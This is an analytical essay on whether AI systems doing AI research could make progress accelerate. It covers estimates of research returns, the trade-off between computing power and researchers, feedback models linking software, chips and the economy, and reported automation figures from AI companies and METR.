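For each of four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one average doubling time for efficiency, measured over a period of between 4 and 21 years. They measured effort by counting the authors who published on each subject. In computer vision (programs that interpret images), efficiency doubled every 9 months from 2012 to 2022. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of the number of authors gives an r of 1.45, which implies that the number of authors doubled about every 13 months.

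Because they had so little data, they used Bayesian inference. They started with a broad assumption, a 90% probability that r lay between 0.03 and 37, and revised it using the one observation. For computer vision, the median was 1.4 and the 90% interval was 0.8 to 2.4. For reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, the median was 1.6 and the interval was 0.5 to 3.7. These intervals assume that Jones's equation is correct and that the number of authors is a good measure of effort, neither of which can be tested with a single observation.

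Some of the observations are themselves rough. The highest median, 3.5, is for SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions. Erdil and colleagues got the two-year doubling time for these solvers by combining Moore's law with a remark in a paper that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

Later estimates fall in a similar range. Chan and colleagues cite work by Ho and Whitfill that puts r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, again with substantial uncertainty. Eth and Davidson broaden the definition of r to include new abilities. They count a gain as a doubling if it adds as much to an AI's intellectual output as doubling its efficiency would. They think new abilities have mattered more than efficiency, and if so, estimates based on efficiency alone are too low.

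If the true yearly saving is tenfold, estimates of r based on a threefold saving should rise by a factor of ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1, because r is a ratio of growth rates. This holds only if progress was that fast in the years when the effort was measured. Epoch AI overstates the correction when it says the estimates should rise "several-fold". It also thinks that the scale-dependent savings pull r down, perhaps by more than this correction raises it.

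### Was it the researchers or the computers?

AI researchers need computers for their experiments as well as for the final training run, so effort includes both labour and computing power. Companies have increased the two together, so it is hard to tell which produced the improvement. The table shows how much the choice of measure matters. It uses simple division and measures effort either by computing power that grows 4.5-fold a year, as in the training runs in Ho and colleagues' data, or by a number of researchers that doubles every 13 months, like the number of authors in computer vision.

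| Yearly saving in computation | r if effort is computing power | r if effort is researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 6-fold | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 10-fold | 1.5 | 3.6 |

The growth rates are only stand-ins, but they show that the same progress can give an r above or below 1. A longer record would not necessarily help. If two series have a correlation of ρ, n observations separate their effects about as well as n(1 − ρ²) observations of uncorrelated series would. Erdil and colleagues found a correlation of 0.974 between research effort and total factor productivity (TFP) in the American economy, so for separating λ from β, their 67 years of data were equivalent to about three years of uncorrelated data. They could not even rule out that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measured it, had no effect on TFP.

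Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to separate labour from computing power by looking at what companies chose to buy. They put both into the research equation:

**dA/dt = θ A^φ F(K, L)^λ**

Here K is the computing power available for experiments, L is labour, and F is the research effort that the two produce together. The exponent φ is 1 − β in the earlier notation. How far extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Demirer and colleagues estimated σ at 0.25 for turning code into finished software.

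Wages at AI companies have risen sharply relative to the price of computation. If that relative price doubles, a company that minimises its costs will multiply its computing power per employee by 2^σ. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and estimated σ at 2.58. On this estimate, companies responded to a doubling of the relative price by using about six times as much computing power per employee, which would make labour and computers good substitutes. For example, researchers with few computers could design their experiments more carefully or run smaller ones.

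But small experiments may not predict well how an idea will work in a large model. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated another version of the equation, in which research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. As those models grow, each experiment needs more computation. This time they estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour can't replace experiments at all.

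The two versions have very different implications for a company that hires more researchers without buying more computers. Suppose labour and computing power have equal weight in F.

| | σ = 2.58 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort after a 10-fold rise in labour | 4.6 times | Unchanged |
| Research effort after a 100-fold rise in labour | 35 times | Unchanged |
| Recalcitrance after a 100-fold rise in labour, if only labour counts as effort and λ is 1 | 2.8 times | 100 times |

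If a growing supply of AI labour did the research on a fixed stock of computers, the condition for progress to keep accelerating would also depend on σ. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, research effort can't rise beyond a limit, and progress accelerates only if ideas become easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

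Neither estimate is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no direct record of the computing power that companies used for experiments, so they assumed it was always a third of what the companies used for training, a ratio that a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the version with large experiments, because it makes the number of such experiments the same for every company and year. The other version is less robust than they suggest. They describe its results as similar in every check, but σ fell from above 1 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computation differently.

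Adding the size of the training runs changed the estimate drastically, which should not have happened if the simpler version were correct. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. They point out that researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, and that more research might improve these predictions. If so, σ might change over time, and a value estimated for 2014 to 2024 would then be a poor guide to later years.

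### Which comparisons are fair?

The table sets the software estimates beside those for the American economy and computer chips.

| System | Period | Measure of improvement | Measure of effort | r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American economy (Bloom and colleagues) | 1930s–2000s | TFP | Research spending divided by graduates' pay | 0.29 | Possibly a factor of three |
| American economy (Erdil and colleagues) | 1948–2014 | TFP | The same | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06, assuming that research raises TFP |
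| Computer chips (Bloom and colleagues) | 1971–2014 | Transistor density | Research spending divided by graduates' pay | 5 | 2.5 to 7, depending on the firms included |
| Stockfish | 2013–2024 | Computation needed for a given strength | Tests per day | 0.82 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | Computation needed for a given performance | Authors | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | Practice needed for a given performance | Authors | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
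| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | Speed gained from better algorithms | Authors | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (a method of finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1998–2018 | Speed gained from better algorithms | Authors | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

These estimates suggest that doubling research effort has usually produced more doublings of efficiency in software than of TFP in the American economy. The intervals for computer vision, SAT solvers and Stockfish all lie entirely above the estimates for the economy. However, this compares single technologies with an average of many, including chips, with an r of 5, and corn, with an r of 0.22. Research on a young technology may also be unusually productive, and r could fall as the technology matures.

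We can't infer from the table that chips were easier to improve than AI software, because each r depends on the scale used to measure improvement. For chips, r is 5 when improvement is measured by transistor density. If the useful work a chip can do rose only as the square root of its density, r would be 2.5 when measured by useful work.

The cutoff of 1 applies to an AI estimate if doubling efficiency doubles the research that a fixed stock of computers can do. This is reasonable to assume for the efficiency of running a model, but most of the studies behind these estimates measured the efficiency of training one. More efficient training may lead to a more capable model, and we would then need to know how much more research that model could do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore multiplies r by the gain in capability from better algorithms and by the gain in research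 from greater capability. It finds almost no evidence on the second of these gains, because studies of how much AI helps researchers seldom report their results in a suitable form.

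## Does AI that does AI research lower recalcitrance?

When AI systems do AI research, they add to the effort behind AI progress. They lower recalcitrance only if they discover something that makes later improvements easier. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and adds AI systems that do as much useful research as another 1,000 people. It progresses twice as fast because optimisation power has doubled, but its models are as hard to improve as before. Now suppose the AI systems find a reliable way to predict from small experiments how a large model will behave. Recalcitrance has then fallen, because the company could switch off its AI researchers, keep the discovery and still progress faster than it did before it had them.

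Extra researchers can raise recalcitrance, because some duplicate one another's work. If λ in Jones's equation is ½, a company that quadruples its research effort only doubles its pace, so each improvement takes twice as much effort. Copies of one model may duplicate more work than people do, since the copies tend to produce the same ideas.

The pace doubles in every row of the table, so faster progress alone doesn't show which of these things has happened.

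| What happened | Effort | Recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|
| AI did as much useful research as the staff | Doubled | Unchanged |
| A discovery halved the work behind each improvement | Unchanged | Halved |
| AI did three times as much research as the staff, but much of it was duplicated work | Quadrupled | Doubled |

Acceleration is also a poor guide to whether the feedback can sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* defines a reproduction number, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the number is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. A company's number could rise above 1 before anyone noticed an acceleration, or stay below 1 while the company made rapid progress.

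The answer also depends on what we count as effort. Bostrom includes the machine's own work, but an investor might count only money. If AI researchers cost less than people, the company makes more progress per dollar, so it looks easier to improve to the investor even if the research is just as hard.

### Three links in the loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* examines when AI could go on improving faster and faster with no growth in human staff or computing power. Tom Cunningham, of the AI testing organisation METR, wrote it with eight other economists. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration" and break the feedback into three links:

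- Better algorithms make AI more capable.
- More capable AI adds to research effort.
- More research effort produces better algorithms.

The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which the result rises when the cause rises by 1%. For the last link, this is the long-run response, r. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three elasticities is more than 1. If the product is ½, a 10% improvement in algorithms eventually leads to a further improvement of 5%, then 2.5%, and the effect dies away.

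Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which builds on the scale that Ho and colleagues devised. The model Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. They estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that research effort also triples, so r is 1. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points, because capability rises by 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of efficiency, and 6.5 × ln 3 ≈ 7. With r at 1, those 7 points would have to triple research effort to keep the loop going. The growth in effort required for each point is

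**1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15, or about 15%**

To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The newer model scores 16 points more. There was no clear evidence in early 2025 that AI made engineers more productive, whereas Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. This gives

**ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09, or about 9% per point**

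The economists conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but is probably strengthening. They point out that research productivity rose much more between GPT-4 and GPT-5 than between GPT-1 and GPT-2.

The weakest estimate is of how much research effort rises with capability. The fourfold gain is the staff's own guess, taken from the documentation of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the economists think it is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even if employees did gain fourfold, total research effort would rise less than fourfold, because research also needs computers. If effort only doubled over the 16 points, it would rise by about 4% per point.

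We can also estimate this response from spending. Earlier studies imply that one extra ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of a model. We can multiply this percentage by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. No company publishes that share, but it would have to be about half to reach the threshold at the 30% figure. At 15%, even spending the entire budget on running AI researchers would fall slightly short. Both figures are uncertain because they date from 2023 and combine studies of different tasks and models.

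The conclusion also depends on r. If Epoch AI is right that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, r more than doubles and the loop falls short by much less. The table repeats the calculation for three rates of progress, with research effort tripling each year in every case.

| Yearly saving in computation | r | Extra research effort needed per ECI point | Rise in effort needed over 16 points |
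|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 12-fold |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9% | 4.5-fold |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 3.2-fold |

At the tenfold rate, a real fourfold rise in research effort would be enough. The gains in METR's survey fall short in every row. In a note about the paper, METR (2026) describes the calibration as "very loose" and says it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Feedback between software, chips and the economy

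The calibration above holds the supply of computers fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which progress in one research sector can speed up others and a richer economy can pay for more research. The paper defines growth as "explosive" if the growth rate keeps rising.

Take just two sectors, software and chips. Let s be the percentage by which the yearly gain in software rises when software is already 1% better, and let h be the same figure for chips. If both are below 1, each sector would slow down on its own in percentage terms. Let a be the effect of 1% better chips on the yearly gain in software, and b the effect of 1% better software on the yearly gain in chips. Growth is then explosive if

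**a × b > (1 − s) × (1 − h)**

With more sectors, the same test uses a matrix of all these effects. Growth is explosive if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole network amplifies an improvement, exceeds 1.

Suppose s and h are both 0.8, so the right-hand side is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If a and b are both 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.09 and growth accelerates, though neither sector could accelerate alone. If AI hardly helps with chip design and b is only 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.015 and growth slows. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why automation can matter. When AI does the research, better software speeds up work on chips, and better chips run more AI researchers. The condition multiplies these two effects, so both must be reasonably strong.

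Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. The simulation produces a singularity within six years if software research is fully automated and other sectors are 5% automated. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.

The weakest part of this forecast is its assumption that AI will be able to do all software research. The simulation shows what might follow, but not how soon AI will reach that point. The economic feedback is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. However, an AI company can buy more computers long before the whole economy grows faster. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, although most of the money they spend still comes from investors.

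The two papers share an author, Basil Halperin, and are compatible. Today's feedback loop could be too weak to sustain an acceleration with a fixed stock of computers, but become strong enough once AI does all the software research and its earnings pay for more chips.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds that each kind of feedback could sustain an acceleration by itself after automation: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These are judgements informed by related mathematical work. They suggest that the slower feedback loops are more dependable. Chip production is slower than software because building a chip factory takes much longer than changing a program.

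### What the companies report

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on automated research. In September 2026 it said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure is based on Epoch AI's scale, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as running from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no humans are involved. Claude "leads" a task if it reaches AL4, which means it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3 it can do large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

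Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. Nobody outside the company has published a check of the result. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access similar to what its employees have.

The 26% doesn't measure how much faster the research has become. If Claude did its share instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with the other tasks, or smaller, if Claude leads a lot of work that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do.

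Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But people have to review that code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* says review has become the constraint, as it did at the software company studied by He and colleagues.

Some of Anthropic's tests come closer to research itself. Its *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, in which a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from the paper's code and data. The best models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. On a test of making code run faster, Claude's speed-up rose from 3-fold to 52-fold in under a year, according to a summary on the blog of Gaugr, a technology vendor. But Anthropic can't expect to make its own training 52 times as fast. If a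 program already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, better use of the chip can at most double its speed.

As of September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace. But the commentator Woodhouse writes in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that in early November it acknowledged its pace could be twice that of 2024 to 2025. Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, quotes a METR report based on private Anthropic data. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused an acceleration in late 2025. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

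This is the best evidence so far that the feedback is substantial, because METR is independent and saw data that others could not. But METR measured progress on Anthropic's own capability index, and the 80% is a guess at AI's share of the increase in pace. If the pace doubled, that share would be 40% of total progress.

The evidence doesn't suggest that recalcitrance has fallen. If AI multiplied research effort by four, as Anthropic's staff believed, and the pace of progress only doubled, then recalcitrance doubled too. If AI only doubled the effort, recalcitrance stayed the same. Both calculations leave out the people and computers that Anthropic added over the period, so recalcitrance is probably higher than they imply. According to Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also argue that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last.

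### What happens when agents do the research

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work. The Help Net Security article *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

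The writer Ramez Naam argues that such data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process. Writing before METR's report from inside Anthropic, he also saw no sign that overall progress had accelerated. He estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. The 9% and 15% of Cunningham and colleagues imply that it needs to be only 1.7 times as strong, but their calculation uses a fourfold gain. If we replace that with the 1.4 to 2 times from METR's survey, the loop needs to be 3.6 to 7.3 times as strong. Much of the gap between the two estimates could therefore come from how far we trust what Anthropic's employees say about their own productivity.

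*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by Kirgis and colleagues, tested agents on questions with no single correct answer. The researchers took two good unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each agent one paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the two papers' authors judged that the agents had made no substantial progress on either question.

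Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training. The authors were better qualified than most reviewers to judge the results, though they may have been hard on approaches that differed from their own. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed, and newer models might do better. Still, the result matches the pattern in OpenAI's data that agents can do much of the research work, but people still have to decide which work is worth doing.

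If so, more agents won't necessarily help. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, far more than the company's human research staff. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises models in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Such models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research that AI produces with a given amount of computation, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. Greater efficiency is like hiring more students, whereas AI needs greater capability to take on tasks that used to require Radford.

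### Will the feedback get stronger?

Gains in AI capability could have a growing effect on research speed as AI takes over more of the work. If AI does its share of research tasks instantly, raising that share from 10% to 15% speeds up research by only 6%, but raising it from 90% to 95% doubles the speed. The 9% per ECI point is an average over a period that began when AI was of little use to researchers, so it may understate the effect of the next point.

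AI's judgement also seems to be improving. Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers on decisions about what to do next in AI research. Its models from 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The share can't have been above 1% at the start, so OpenAI came to rely on such models only recently.

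The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, thinks that AI will soon make the kind of progress in AI research that it has made in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and he says that one has now solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. He argues that in both fields great persistence can uncover many results that people have missed. The comparison is strongest for tasks such as making code faster, where a computer can check each attempt immediately. A new design for a large model is harder to check, since researchers may have to train the model to find out whether it works.

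The need for experiments could therefore slow the feedback loop. In 2024, OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development computing power on final training runs and nearly all the rest on experiments. If AI labour can't replace these experiments, which is possible given Whitfill and Wu's data, adding many more AI researchers to a company will mostly make them wait longer for computing power.

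Better algorithms may also be of little use without bigger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training computation (T) multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithmic quality (A). If T is 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising A further has no effect unless T also increases. They add that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because their computers kept getting larger. If computing power stopped growing, they might look for different algorithms.

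AI may also be able to improve only some parts of training. Progress would then speed up and then stall, unless AI learned to improve the other parts. A shortage of good training data could also limit progress, since better algorithms may not make up for it. Political opposition could slow the supply of computers. In the first three months of 2026, local protests led American developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects.

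Opinion has nevertheless shifted towards a stronger loop. In August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective computing power would triple in speed by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8%. Several forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's report from inside Anthropic, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time*. Paul Christiano, who had long argued for a gradual takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon. The blog's author puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting to a single report.

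AI companies could test the main disagreement with an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly giving research teams different amounts of labour and computing power, and using AI labour to keep the cost down. If teams with ten times the AI labour but the same computing power made little extra progress, computing power would be the bottleneck. A company could then take the extra labour away. If those teams still improved models faster than the others, that would be evidence that their discoveries had lowered recalcitrance.
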